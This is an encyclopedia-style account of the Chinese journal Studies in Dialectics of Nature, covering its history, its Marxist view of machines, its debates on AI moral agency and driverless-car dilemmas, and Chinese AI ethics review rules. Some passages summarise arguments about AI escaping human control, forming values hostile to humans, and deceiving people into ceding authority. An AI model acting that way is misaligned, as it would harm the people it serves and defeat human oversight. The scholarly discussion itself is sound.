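# Studies in Dialectics of Nature: a Chinese philosophy journal and its work on AI ethics

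## The journal and its field before the turn to AI, 1985 to 2016

*Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法研究, *Ziran Bianzhengfa Yanjiu*) is a Chinese monthly for the philosophy of science and technology. It is named after dialectics of nature, a Chinese academic field that began with the study of an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels and now includes philosophy of science, history of technology, science policy and environmental thought. Since 2017 Chinese philosophers have also debated the ethics of artificial intelligence in the journal. By then it was more than thirty years old, and its field already had a settled way of thinking about machines.

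The Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, the field's professional association, publishes the journal. In *The Integration of Scientific and Technological Achievements with Dialectical Thought*, the philosopher Liu Dachun dates the Society to 1981 and the journal to 1985. Liu Xiaoting's *The Path and Development Trend of Sinicization of Dialectics of Nature* (2024) appeared in volume 40, which is consistent with a 1985 start. According to Oriprobe's catalogue entry, *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (2003), issue 12 of 2003 carries an index for the whole year, so the journal was a monthly by then at the latest.

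The journal is on the source list of the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), which counts heavily in Chinese academic careers, and on Peking University's list of core journals. The database record for Liu Xiaoting's article gives the journal's impact factor as 0.395, or roughly four citations a year for every ten recent articles. This low figure suggests that the journal's standing comes more from the lists and its position in a fairly small field than from citations. Santos, Sharif and Xing (2023), in *Translating STS in China*, call it one of the two most influential Chinese journals in the philosophy of science and technology.

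Readers often confuse *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* with another journal, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*. Their Chinese titles differ only in the last word (*yanjiu*, "studies", versus *tongxun*, "bulletin"), and many scholars write for both journals.

| | *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* | *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese title | 自然辩证法研究 | 自然辩证法通讯 |
| Start | 1985 | 1979 |
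| Owner | Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| ISSN | 1000-8934 | 1000-0763 |

The older *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* belongs to the scientific establishment. According to its *About the Journal* page, the Chinese Academy of Sciences supervises it, Deng Xiaoping gave personal instructions about it in 1978, and its first president was the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Its origins may predate 1979, since Oriprobe's entry for the journal gives that as the founding year but also lists volumes from 1956 to 1966.

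### From Engels's manuscript to a Chinese discipline

Engels described the plan to Marx in a letter of 30 May 1873. He wanted to show that nature develops dialectically, by the same three general laws that he and Marx saw in history. The first is that gradual changes in quantity turn into changes of kind, as when water warms degree by degree and then boils. The second is that opposites depend on and pass into each other. The third is that each stage of a development negates the one before it and is negated in turn.

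Engels never finished *Dialectics of Nature*. In 1876 the German Social Democrats wanted a reply to Eugen Dühring, a critic of Marxism, and writing it took him two years. After Marx's death in 1883, Engels worked on the remaining volumes of *Capital*. He left four bundles of paper, which Liu Dachun counts as 181 pieces: ten essays, two outlines, and 169 notes and fragments. Most of this was unpublished until 1925, when David Ryazanov's institute in Moscow published the whole.

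Du Weizhi's Chinese translation followed in 1932, and Communist cadres were studying an abridged version in the 1940s. In 1956 the new People's Republic made dialectics of nature an academic discipline, with a twelve-year research plan and a research group at the Academy of Sciences. According to Santos and colleagues, the discipline gave the Party's modernisation programme a scientific justification and gave officials a procedure for telling "good" science from "bad" and thereby controlling scientists.

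That grip loosened after 1978. Scholars in the field translated Western work on science and offered advice on science policy. Their audience grew enormously because dialectics of nature became a compulsory course for postgraduates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. Santos and colleagues date the requirement to 1981. Liu Dachun says the course was officially listed as a Marxist theory course in 1987, so the later date may mark a change of status more than the start of teaching. Either way, universities across the country needed teachers for the course, who in turn needed somewhere to publish.

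In 1987 the State Council's degrees committee also renamed the discipline "philosophy of science and technology (dialectics of nature)", a branch of philosophy, according to *复印报刊资料科技哲学卷文献计量分析*, a statistical study of the field's literature (Jiang et al., 2019). The old name remained in the brackets and on the covers of the journals.

Yu Guangyuan, an economist who had helped translate Engels and was the first chief editor of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, called the field a "big pocket". Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Research on the Theoretical Approach and Independent Construction Paradigm of STS*, use the phrase to describe the field's openness to any topic concerning how science, technology and society affect one another. Tang (2025), in *Chinese Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology*, describes an English selection of work the journal published between 1979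 and 1985. Its subjects include philosophical problems in cosmology, Chinese medicine and the idea of a self-regulating body, and the *Book of Changes* and mathematics. The selection also includes an essay by Xu Liangying on science and democracy.

The most important import was science and technology studies (STS), the international field that treats science as a social activity with a history. Chinese scholars took it up in the 1980s. Tsinghua University opened an institute for it in 1985, and the Society held the first national symposium on it in 1993. Between about 2000 and 2005, Zeng Guoping of Tsinghua and other philosophers of technology campaigned to make STS a separate discipline, and many of them wanted Chinese Marxism to be among its foundations. Guo Yuanlin objected in 2007 that the campaign borrowed a Western label to prop up an old Marxist discipline. The campaign failed, but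 the research continued under several names.

Scholars disagree about whether this widening was growth or slow dissolution. Gao (2016), in *From dialectics of nature to STS*, sees a gradual decline of dialectics of nature after the Western approaches arrived. Liu Xiaoting, writing in the journal, warns that the discipline is splitting for a second time and is in danger of becoming "hollow". Jiang et al. attribute to Wu Guosheng an older complaint that the field's name has long not matched its substance. These writers seem to be right that the doctrine no longer holds the field together. But the posts, the compulsory course and the journals have survived, and they can take up a new subject quickly because almost nothing falls outside their remit.

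### The Marxist account of technology

One part of the doctrine, the part about machines, did stay in use. In *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Lan explains it with quotations from Marx and then applies it to AI.

It begins with tools such as the spade and the hand loom, which extend what the body can do but rely on a person for power and skill. Machines extend human abilities further, but they are still human purposes in material form. Marx called them "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand".

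Machinery also belongs to the forces of production, which are the people, skills, instruments and materials a society can use to make things. A steam-driven mill speeds up spinning, but it also changes which jobs exist, what each worker does, and how their work fits together. Lan concedes that none of this was original to Marx, since Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Saint-Simon had all stressed technology's role in production.

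Historical materialism's distinctive claim about technology is that how a society organises production shapes the effects of its machines as well as its institutions. People always use machines within relations of production, the arrangements that determine who owns the equipment, directs the work and keeps the product. "A cotton-spinning machine is a machine for spinning cotton", Marx wrote, and it becomes capital only under certain conditions. If a new machine halves the labour needed to make a bale of yarn, its owner can halve the working day, or keep the day as it was and dismiss half the workers.

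The second choice leads to alienation, in which people's own product becomes a power over them that they do not control. For example, a spinner's labour in a mill may help to pay for a faster machine. The machine then sets her pace, the yarn belongs to someone else, and the better the machine runs, the easier she is to replace.

The strength of the third step depends on the direction of causation between technology and ownership. Marx also wrote, in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Read literally, that is technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change and ownership follows. Authors in the journal knew the problem. Liu Li's contribution to the last issue of 2003 is titled "Marx Is Not a Technological Determinist". Lan agrees and holds that relations of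 production influence the direction, scope and speed of technical development.

This reading has its own weakness. Lan concludes that socialist conditions at last make it possible for technology to serve everyone's free development. But the people who own a technology may not be the ones who direct it. A state-owned mill can drive its spinners as hard as a private one if they have no say in how it runs, and the account is little help with that case unless it treats direction and ownership as separate questions. Zhang and Yao state the principle more loosely, saying that the good and bad effects of technology depend on the nature of the social system and on how people use the technology. Including how people use it leaves room for rules, professional duties and ethics, which a strict focus on ownership tends to leave out.

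### What the journal printed in 2016

Issue 10 of 2016 contains 21 articles, as listed in Oriprobe's *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (2016). Judging by their titles, they fall roughly into the following groups.

| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics, mind, language and method | 5 | Identity of material things; theories of innate knowledge; scientific reasoning |
| Environment | 3 | Marx's view of nature; David Harvey's dispute with John Bellamy Foster over ecology |
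| Animals | 2 | Tom Regan's theory of animal rights; early anti-cruelty provisions in North America |
| Information | 2 | Luciano Floridi's information ethics; Chinese research on information |
| Technology and its assessment | 2 | Genetically modified organisms; the sharing economy |
| Research funding | 2 | Corruption in research funds; evaluation of public research |
| History of science and technology | 2 | Technology and the "great divergence"; the Kangxi emperor and Western learning |
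| Chinese philosophy and law | 2 | A Daoist commentator on the *Daodejing*; number in the development of law |
| Teaching | 1 | Dialectics-of-nature teachers and research integrity |

Some of these titles could go in another row without changing the general picture. Three of the 21 mention Marx or dialectics, and one of those three is about the people who teach the compulsory course. None of the 21 is about the ethics of AI.

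The article on Floridi comes closest to AI ethics. Floridi, an Italian philosopher, argues that everything that exists as information has some moral worth, however slight, and that destroying or degrading it, which he calls "entropy", is a harm. His theory extends moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally whether or not anyone can hold them responsible, far beyond humans and animals. The article on Regan, by two authors from Guangdong, criticises a much narrower theory, which gives rights to any creature that is the "subject of a life", with experiences and a welfare of its own. Contributors were therefore already disputing what earns a being moral consideration, but they were not yet asking the question about machines.

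The December 2003 list looks surprisingly similar. Of its twenty full-length articles, one defends Marx against the charge of determinism, one is about alienation, and one is about the social responsibility of dialectics of nature. The rest include articles on Karl Popper's ideas about falsification, Heidegger on architecture, Confucian ecology, the fiftieth anniversary of the double helix, and China's cooperation with other countries in space. The issue stands out for the short reminiscences at the back, in which older members recall their lives in the field, one of them at the Daqing oilfield.

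The counts of Marxist titles, three in twenty and three in twenty-one, come from single issues, which cannot establish continuity or decline because a special theme or an editor's backlog can fill one. Titles also undercount Marxist work, since an author can reason as a Marxist about research funding without saying so in the title. Santos and colleagues provide better evidence from some fifteen years of both journals. They found more work drawing on international STS, with historical materialism still an important approach, though they call their survey brief.

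The first issue of 2016 comes a little closer to the journal's later work on AI. Oriprobe lists two dozen articles in it. Huang Shanshan's has "AI" in the title, but its subject is abductive argument, or inference from evidence to its best explanation, and it uses AI as a model of reasoning for the philosophy of science. Wu Wenqing and Guo Jianping write on the cyber ethics of the American philosopher Richard Spinello. No title in this list or the other two mentions robots. Chen Shiwei, from a school of Marxism in Jiangxi, contributes "Ethical Governance of Big Data Technology's Alienation". The title already applies "alienation", the old word for the spinner's predicament, to a digital technology. The remedy it gives is governance, and it doesn't mention who owns the data.

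## Can a machine be a moral agent? The debate from 2017 to 2026

Chinese work on AI ethics grew quickly after July 2017, when the State Council published a national plan for developing AI. That November, *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* published He Hongpeng's five-page article on the ethical dilemmas of driverless cars, their causes and possible remedies. Driverless cars were a convenient starting point for philosophers because the cars can kill people, someone has to write their rules in advance, and philosophers can discuss them without first deciding whether they have minds.

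### The passenger and the pedestrians

Suppose a driverless car is carrying one passenger when five people step into the road against the lights. It can't stop in time. If it keeps going it will kill the five, and if it swerves into a tree it will kill the passenger.

Under a utilitarian rule, the car chooses the option with less expected harm, regardless of the pedestrians' offence. Here swerving would cause one death and staying on course would cause five, so the car swerves. Real outcomes are uncertain, so the car has to weigh them by probability. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and staying on course would kill each of n pedestrians with probability q, the car swerves whenever p is less than n times q. For example, if staying on course gives each of two pedestrians an even chance of dying, the expected toll is one death, so the car swerves even if the crash has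 a 90 per cent chance of killing its passenger.

In "Confucian Robotic Ethics" (2017), the philosopher JeeLoo Liu draws on research by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues to argue that the public may approve of such a car's choice as just and still refuse to buy the car unless it guarantees the passenger's safety. A buyer will be the passenger on every trip, whereas a member of the public is just as likely to be one of the people in the road. Hou Naizhen (2022) summarises Liu's paper in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese AI ethics.

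If buyers refuse utilitarian cars, the utilitarian rule can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Chu Chencheng, in *The Criminal-Law Justification for Solving the "Trolley Problem" in Programming Automated Cars*, attributes 90 per cent of accidents with human drivers to human error, so a slow switch to driverless cars means more deaths. In an invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city. Replacing them all with cars that protect their passengers would cut the deaths to 12, and replacing them all with utilitarian cars would cut them to 10. But if the utilitarian rule puts off half the buyers, the remaining human drivers will kill 50 people and the cars 5. A consistent utilitarian might therefore prefer the passenger-protecting car, or a law that gives buyers no choice.

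Liu's own solution is a Confucian rule of loyalty, under which a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. A car's role is to keep its passenger safe, so it should not hit a tree to save several pedestrians. This depends heavily on how one describes the role, since human drivers also owe something to people outside the car. Wu Tongli objected in the journal *Wen Shi Zhe* in 2020 that a car might reasonably prioritise a pregnant woman or a child in the road over the adults inside it. The same year, Fang Xudong complained in *Chinese Medical Ethics* that a robot that puts its role first would be morally indifferent. Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, thought that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, whatever their job.

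Other authors doubt that moral theory can supply the rule at all. Bai Huiren (2019), in *The Dilemma of "Moral Algorithm" for Automated Vehicles*, rejects both a random choice and a free decision by a fully informed AI, and concludes that cars need a preset moral algorithm. But Bai also thinks no single moral principle can provide it, because existing principles conflict too much and human judgements vary too much with the situation. Manufacturers are therefore obliged to preset an algorithm without a method for choosing it.

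In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, Li Dashan distinguishes first-order algorithms, such as those for recognising traffic law, from higher-order ones such as utilitarianism, and proposes doing without the higher-order ones. Li wants to build an expert driver and thinks utilitarian calculation would interfere with its expertise. Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun reply in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?* that algorithms for obeying the law and driving safely aren't really moral algorithms, so Li's distinction isn't useful. They want the government to impose one standard on the whole industry. Both articles appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*.

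Luo and Mei make the stronger case. Even a car that only follows traffic law will do something when every option is bad, and whoever wrote its braking and steering software has influenced what it does. Luo and Mei's mandatory standard would also solve the buyers' problem, because no one could choose a car that favors its passengers more. But they expect wide discussion to resolve the disagreement over what the rule should be, and Bai gives good reasons to doubt that.

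Chu argues that a programmer who favours passengers can't easily plead necessity for the pedestrians' deaths, and that one who favours pedestrians can't rely on the passengers' consent. Chu proposes applying the doctrine of permitted risk, which allows an activity if its overall benefits are large enough and those who carry it out take the best precautions, as set by law. A programmer who met that standard would not be criminally liable for the rare fatal choice.

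### Quasi-subjects and quasi-others

Writers on driverless cars treat the machine as something that carries out a rule. Whether the machine could itself be responsible for following that rule is a question about subjectivity (主体性), the standing of a being that acts from its own will and awareness. Chinese authors often use the same word, *zhuti*, for "subject" and "agent", which makes it easy to confuse whether a machine is a subject with whether it is an agent. In *Robot Ethics*, Yan Kunru (2019) distinguishes the ethics of how people design and treat robots from the ethics of how machines behave towards people. A robot could raise problems of both kinds without being a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible.

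In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Renmin University of China*, Duan Weiwen gave the debate one of its lasting terms, "quasi-subject". Duan applies it to AI systems because they imitate the functions of a subject, as people designed them to, but have no will, self-awareness or freedom of their own. Duan also replaces the division between humans and AI with a relationship between four parties: whoever controls the system, the AI, its designer, and ordinary users. On this view, investigators should separate responsibility for control from responsibility for design when something goes wrong.

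That advice is practical when someone can trace the machine's faults. If a care robot drops a patient because the hospital disabled a sensor, the fault lies in how the robot was controlled, and if the arm was too weak, the fault lies in the design. Duan's scheme is harder to apply to a robot that learned the fatal movement after delivery, because neither its designer nor its controller chose that movement.

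Wu Tongli went further than Duan in the 2020 article against Liu. Wu mainly disputed the belief that people can write a complete rulebook and that a robot that strictly follows it will avoid moral danger. Wu argued that Confucian virtues depend on the situation, so turning them into rules loses most of their meaning. In Wu's view, an AI that can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules to reach a decision has real autonomy, and people should recognise it as a moral agent.

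The last step is the weak one, because adjusting rules shows flexibility, and many flexible systems are not to blame for anything. A navigation program changes its route when a road closes, but no one would hold it responsible for a late arrival. Moral agency also seems to require that the system can grasp why a rule matters, or at least respond to criticism of its choice. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Dalian University of Technology*, Liu Yong'an argues that it requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. On Liu's account, current AI lacks this because it has no biological basis for experience, no first-person point of view and no emotion.

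In *Studies in Ethics* in 2020, Dai Yibin accepted that robots have no mental states and so cannot be moral agents, but thought they might become moral patients. Dai adapted the ideas of Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who held that the face of another person makes a moral demand on us before we reason about it. Levinas thought the self depends on the other, whereas Dai's robot would be a "quasi-other" that depends on us. Dai limited this status to robots that have learned language and can actively approach people, as a care robot does with an old person, and to robots with which people have a meaningful relationship.

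This explains why kicking a companion robot in front of its owner seems wrong. It gives less reason to think the robot itself is wronged, because the owner's distress would explain the wrongness equally well. A status based on attachment is also unstable, since two identical robots would differ in status if one family loved theirs and another kept theirs in a cupboard.

Cheng (2019), writing in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, considers the more distant possibility that robots escape human control. Cheng argues that people could not then go on treating robots as before, because the relationship would differ from those people have with machines, animals and one another. Cheng also does not think human supremacy is self-evident, and suggests that humans respond by evolving further through their own efforts, living alongside the robots, or merging with them.

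### Where the debate took place

Hou's survey covers notable Chinese work from July 2017 to January 2021, including the articles by Duan, Wu, Dai and Liu Yong'an. It cites 18 articles from 14 Chinese periodicals, but none from *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, even though He Hongpeng's article falls within the period and Hou discusses driverless cars at some length.

One selective survey can't show that *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* was unimportant. Hou says the survey isn't meant to be complete, and two of its three main themes are about Chinese thought, on which specialists usually publish elsewhere. The survey also omits the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*. But the other theme is whether AI can be a subject, which is a central question for a journal in the philosophy of technology, and Hou covers it using only other periodicals. *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* is a "core journal"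 because it is on Peking University's list. That doesn't make it a core journal on AI ethics, and Hou's survey is evidence against that claim for these years.

### Yuan Wei's Marxist argument

Historical materialism, the field's own doctrine, suggests a quite different approach to the machine's status. Yuan Wei (2021) sets it out clearly in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* The article appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which shares this doctrine with *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*.

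Yuan begins with practice, which in Marxist philosophy means purposeful activity that changes the world. People have a goal before they act. Marx's example was the architect, who, unlike the bee, plans a structure in his head before building it. People also invent things that nature would never produce, and they know what they are doing. Yuan holds that AI does none of this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not know it was playing Go. AI executes instructions, either directly or through a learning algorithm whose limits people have set.

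Practice also changes the people who engage in it. A carpenter puts skill and intention into a table and learns about wood from making it. Yuan argues that AI has no needs or ideals to put into an object and gains no real knowledge from making one. In Yuan's view, AI is a product of human labour that embodies human powers, a "machine 2.0" that replaces some mental work as earlier machines replaced physical work. Yuan concludes that AI cannot surpass humans in every respect or rule them.

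If AI has no purposes, its benefits and dangers must come from how people use it, which depends largely on who owns it and what their society values. Yuan expects AI under capitalism to put people out of work, widen inequality, turn private information into a commodity and make wars more dangerous. Under socialism, he expects the same labour-saving system to give everyone more free time. Some risk would remain, for example if people in a dispute used AI to attack one another, but Yuan considers it small and controllable.

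The part about ownership explains as much about AI as it did about the spinning machine. But the contrast between capitalism and socialism fits China awkwardly, because companies such as Tencent develop AI there for profit.

The larger problem is that Yuan moves from "AI cannot practise" to "AI cannot rule". Yuan assumes that anyone who fears domination by AI must think of it as a superior kind of human. But a trading program can wreck a market without knowing what money is, and a system that controls power stations or weapons could do much more harm without wanting anything in Yuan's sense. Yuan's premise that AI cannot create anything is also harder to defend now. Even Yang Jianlei, a Marxist writing in the Communist Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, credits AI with an emerging ability to make scientific discoveries. Yang's *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (2026) still describes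 AI as materialised labour without independent awareness, value judgement or moral responsibility.

In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun reject the assumption that machines can never have minds. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, and on the related idea that different materials can support the same state. If both are right, conscious AI is possible in theory, and humans might one day share a society with it. This argument removes Liu Yong'an's objection about biology only for readers who already accept functionalism.

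### The journal's articles of 2024

By 2024 *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* was regularly publishing work on AI ethics. At least five articles that year dealt with moral status, responsibility or the values of AI, and another examined how ChatGPT affects the production of knowledge.

In January, Liu Zhen (2024) argued in *Is It Moral to Create Artificial People?* that no one should design artificial people for any purpose, because designing them is incompatible with respecting their autonomy. Liu treats robots of metal and rubber as a separate case, and holds that they can become moral subjects only if their minds "awaken". Liu is right to consider the maker's conduct before the machine's rights, but the claim that design and autonomy exclude each other is weak. Parents shape their children's characters for years, and the children can still run their own lives, so the objection must be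 to particular kinds of design, such as building a person to serve. The awakening criterion is also hard to apply, since a maker would need some way to detect awakening.

In *The Moral Status of Intelligent Machines in the Symbiotic Perspective*, Zhao Bin and Tian Tianzeng (2024) try to avoid a weakness in relational theories like Dai's, under which a machine loses its moral status when people lose interest in it. Their model is biological symbiosis, in which different kinds of organisms live together, as fungi and algae do in a lichen. They argue that humans and intelligent machines form a similar network, and that the machines have intrinsic value because they help maintain it.

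The comparison makes the relationship more stable, since a society can depend on machines that nobody is fond of. But keeping a network going is a clear case of instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else. A sewage system sustains city life without having any moral claim on the residents. Zhao and Tian also need an account of what is good for a machine, because mutual symbiosis benefits both partners. Repairs and electricity keep a machine running, but that alone is no reason to think they are good for it.

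Two further articles turned from what people owe machines to who is responsible for them. In September, Chen Shiwei (2024) argued in *Discussion on the Public Ethical Responsibility of Developing AI* that ordinary people have a duty to follow AI's operating rules, use it only for its intended purposes, protect it, contribute data and seek compensation. Some of this is sensible. For example, a driver who sleeps while using a system that requires supervision is partly to blame if the car crashes. But seeking compensation sounds more like a right than a duty, and a duty to contribute data needs a limit that protects privacy.

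In October 2024, Zhang Yunlong and Cao Aoqi proposed in *From Conceptual Engineering to Distributed Responsibility* that the robot itself share responsibility, as a response to the responsibility gap. Suppose a warehouse robot learns a faster way to turn and injures a worker. The designer could not have foreseen the movement, the manufacturer built the robot correctly, and the warehouse followed the manual. The robot made the movement, but it does not seem to be the kind of thing we can blame. If responsibility requires control, it is hard to find anyone who had enough control to be held responsible.

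Zhang and Cao respond with conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of a concept so that it serves its purpose better. They base responsibility on cooperation rather than control. Designers, manufacturers, users and robots cooperate to produce the result, so each bears a share of the responsibility, the robot as a "quasi-moral agent".

It is doubtful that the robot can bear a share of the responsibility. Engineers can retrain or scrap it, but that doesn't show it is responsible, since they would also repair or scrap a faulty lift. In *The Attribution of Moral Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence*, published in a different journal, *Studies in Philosophy of Science and Technology*, Ma Shuaichao and Zhu Zhifang (2024) reach the opposite conclusion to Zhang and Cao. They draw on the English philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude,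 which people direct at others as responsible persons, with the objective attitude they take towards something they have to manage. Ma and Zhu think only the objective attitude is appropriate towards AI, so its developers, managers and users bear all the responsibility. Zhang and Cao could keep most of their proposal without the robot, because sharing blame among the humans who cooperated already closes much of the gap.

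### Alignment and risks from the system itself

In December the journal published a paper on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Shen Xiangping (2024), in *Value Alignment and Human Value Consensus and Its Survival Rationality*, distinguishes a minimum aim of preventing something worse from a maximum aim of achieving something better. Both presuppose that humans agree on some values. Shen looks for that agreement in the "common values of humanity", a phrase from Chinese diplomacy, which Shen considers more inclusive, more adaptable and better at explaining than "universal values", a phrase many Chinese writers associate with the West. Like Duan, Shen calls AI a quasi-subject and wants the search for consensus to increasingly take it into account.

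Shen is right that the technical problem of alignment contains a political one. But an adaptable consensus is a poor target for engineers. People can all endorse fairness and still disagree about whether an admissions system should favour poorer applicants, and the engineers have to choose one answer.

The next month, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* published Xia Yonghong's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which bears directly on Yuan's argument. Xia thinks current alignment methods fail because human values rest on common sense that no one can fully encode. For instance, someone who tells an AI to tidy a room may not add that it should keep the child's drawing on the floor. Xia's technical solution is AI that learns what is relevant by acting in the world and so forms its own values from the bottom up. But those values might be hostile to humans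 and threaten their survival.

If Xia is right, part of the danger comes from the system's own behaviour, and changing its owner will not remove that part. A well-meaning public laboratory could build such a machine as easily as a greedy company could. Xia's remedy, "value symbiosis" between humans and machines, is less convincing, because symbiosis breaks down when there is hostility. Not building machines that form their own values seems the more obvious precaution.

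Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, also blame the view of technology as a mere tool. They fear that people will start to take their values from AI, beginning with deception, continuing as humans cede authority, and ending in "reverse colonisation". They propose to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. This is a strange response to a deceptive system, because it gives the system more standing when people have the least reason to trust it.

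Marxist authors have continued to argue that only humans can be moral agents. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026), in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, warns that treating AI as a moral subject would create a new kind of alienation. People would hand over their moral judgement, and blaming the machine would hide who holds power. This is a serious objection to Zhang and Cao, because a manufacturer could shift its share of the blame onto the robot in their account. *When Technology Meets the Humanities* (*Qilu Evening News*, 2026) reports that the Russian scholar Han Yili similarly argued, at the Shandong dialectics-of-nature society's meeting in autumn 2026, that the greatest present risk is people giving up their own subjectivity, not AI becoming conscious.

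Neither answers Xia, because a system can behave dangerously whether or not it is conscious or counts as a subject. A better Marxist reply would be that owners decide when to release a system they don't fully control, and that competition for profit pushes them to release it early. This would again connect the system's behaviour to the mode of production, but a socialist laboratory would still need to find out whether its machine was safe.

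## Articles on governance and Chinese AI policy, 2017 to 2026

In the journal's articles on governance, philosophers discuss who should check that a machine is safe, and how. Whoever does this needs access to the machine and the authority to stop its release. The clearest example is Wu Hong and Du Yanyong's "AI Ethics Governance: From Principles to Action", a six-page article in the April 2021 issue. The Chinese government addressed the same subject in those years, first in a plan, then in principles and finally in binding rules. Comparing the dates of the articles and policies gives some idea of who influenced whom.

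Chen Shiwei's article on the "ethical governance" of big data appeared in the journal in January 2016, eighteen months before the national AI plan. In another journal that year, Du proposed making AI safe by building ethics into products, limiting where people use AI, and limiting how intelligent it becomes.

These proposals differ in how easy they would be to enforce. An inspector can usually see whether a hospital is using a system where the law forbids it. Building ethics into a product is harder because someone has to choose the ethics first, as the dispute over driverless cars showed. Limiting intelligence is harder still, since regulators would need a way to measure it and each developer would gain by going slightly over the limit. But such a limit is best suited to the danger Xia Yonghong later described, because a system with hostile values of its own can do more harm the more capable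 it is.

### The plan, the principles and the norms

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation AI Development Plan* on 8 July 2017. Zhu Junhua (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, writes that the plan called for research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and aimed to create laws and an ethical framework. Under the plan, China was to have ethical norms and regulations in some fields by 2020 and a first general system of AI laws, norms and policies by 2025.

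In 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance drafted eight principles for the Ministry of Science and Technology: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance, which means adjusting the rules quickly as the technology changes.

Suppose a hospital buys a system for reading X-rays that misses more tumours in older patients. This violates the fairness principle, but the principle doesn't specify who should have tested the system on older patients, how many missed tumours are too many, or who can take the system out of use. Wu and Du's title refers to this gap between principle and practice. Zhu Junhua cites international studies from 2018 and 2019 in which researchers had already complained that organisations were writing guidelines without acting on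 them.

On 25 September 2021, five months after Wu and Du's article, the expert committee published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They were probably not a response to the article. Their stated purpose is to carry out the 2017 plan and work out the 2019 principles in detail, and the committee had probably started before April, since it went through research, drafting and consultation before publishing. The article could still have affected the wording, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of that.

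There is better evidence that people close to policy read Wu and Du. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021), lists the article first in its references. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded this work through two consultancy projects. Liu, Yang and Gao recommend extending regulation in stages as AI advances, combining ethics with law and policy, and setting up ethics bodies at several levels. They also want enough room for public speech that everyone affected can join the discussion of AI safety.

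The citation shows that Wu and Du's work reached policy advice, but it may not show that the work shaped that advice. Liu, Yang and Gao submitted their manuscript on 28 February 2021, before the April issue, and revised it on 27 April. They probably added the citation during revision, when most of the argument already existed.

### How ethics review works

The later rules rely on ethics review, in which a committee examines a research or technology project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a 2022 policy document on science ethics set the overall design, and later rules made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work. In September 2023, ten government, Party, academic and military bodies issued the general rules, the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*. These apply to many sciences and cover work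 such as research with human participants.

A draft specifically for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, followed in August 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it. In its introduction to the translation, CSET describes the purpose of review as confirming that a technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. "Ethics" in these rules therefore includes some matters that a philosopher would call political.

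The final version is the *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). It is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued, but the ministry did not announce it until 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. It drops respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability from the draft's general principles and adds privacy, though reviewers must still check that responsibility is traceable.

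If a company is developing a system that decides, largely on its own, which emergency patients see a doctor first, the project leader applies to the company's ethics committee with a description of the algorithm, the data, the tests and the intended users. The application also needs a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members then meet, and they must include people with backgrounds in AI, its applications, ethics and law.

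The committee asks whether the benefits justify the risks and whether the training data and design are fair. It also considers whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether the developer explains how it works, whether logs allow responsibility to be traced, and whether private data is secure. The committee normally decides within 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. A low-risk project can go through a simpler procedure with two reviewers.

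The emergency system needs a second examination, by outside experts, because the ministries' list for such examinations includes highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. The list also covers human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The experts report within 30 days, and the company's committee considers their opinion when making its decision. After approval, the committee normally must recheck the project at least every six months.

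The measures specify who examines a system and when, which the 2019 principles left open. Each committee still decides what counts as fair, so suppliers to two hospitals could get different decisions on the same error rate. In most cases, the company that wants approval also appoints and pays the reviewers. The measures require the company to protect the reviewers' independence, but outside experts review only projects on the list.

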